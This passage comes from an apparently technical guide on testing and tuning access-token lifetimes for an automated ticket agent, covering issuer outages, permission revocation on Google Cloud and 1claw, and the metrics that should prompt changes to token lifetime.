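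In the second test, a five-minute block that starts two minutes after a renewal ends before the agent needs the issuer, so the agent would pass without being tested. The company should also start a three-minute call near the end of the block and set the test service's clock a minute fast. During a second block, lasting 25 minutes, the agent should stop when its token expires and alert somebody. It should later resume without sending any reply twice.

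If the agent gets its tokens from a broker, the company should repeat the test for each part of the broker. Hartman's broker issues no credentials when its policy service, vault or audit log is down, so a failure in any of them counts as an issuer outage.

How to withdraw permission in the third test depends on the platform. On Google Cloud, a program that obtains a service account token by impersonation gets no refresh token, so removing its Service Account Token Creator role should block its next token request. Its current token will still work until it expires. With 1claw, changing an agent's policy revokes all its current tokens, but 1claw's software automatically fetches a new one. The run may continue, so the company has to check that the new token lacks the withdrawn permission.

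The fourth test needs many rounds because collisions are intermittent. If a fault appears in one round out of 20, a single round has a 95% chance of missing it, but 100 rounds have only a 0.6% chance of missing it.

After these tests, the agent could handle a small share of the tickets for a few nights. Google Workspace similarly recommends trying session limits on a small group of users first.

### Measurements that should prompt a change

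The most useful measurement is how much time the old token has left when its replacement arrives. For the ticket agent, this should normally be almost ten minutes. If it falls below four minutes, the old token could no longer cover a three-minute call plus a one-minute clock difference. The company should then lengthen the lifetime or find out why renewal was so slow, even if no run has failed yet.

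The longest call can also take more time as customers' histories grow. If it takes five minutes instead of three, the minimum lifetime rises from 18 minutes to 22, so a 20-minute token is too short.

A change in the agent's workload can lower the maximum tolerable lifetime. If the number of tickets doubled and the company raised the database limit to 20 records a minute, the maximum would fall to 15 minutes. That is below the minimum, so the company would need one of the remedies for conflicting limits. A new permission could also lower the maximum, so the company should return to the second step whenever it grants one.

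A rise in 429 errors from the issuer means the agents are requesting tokens too often or all at once. Staggering the renewals is the first thing to try. One-hour tokens would cut requests by two-thirds, but the company would have to halve the record limit to keep the possible loss within 300 records.

Response drills can justify a longer lifetime. If the services check tokens with the issuer, and the team repeatedly detects and revokes a test token within ten minutes at night, extending the lifetime from 20 minutes to an hour adds little exposure. A failed run of the tool is not enough reason to extend it. An `invalid_grant` error, for example, usually comes from the refresh token, so a longer-lived access token would only delay the next failure.
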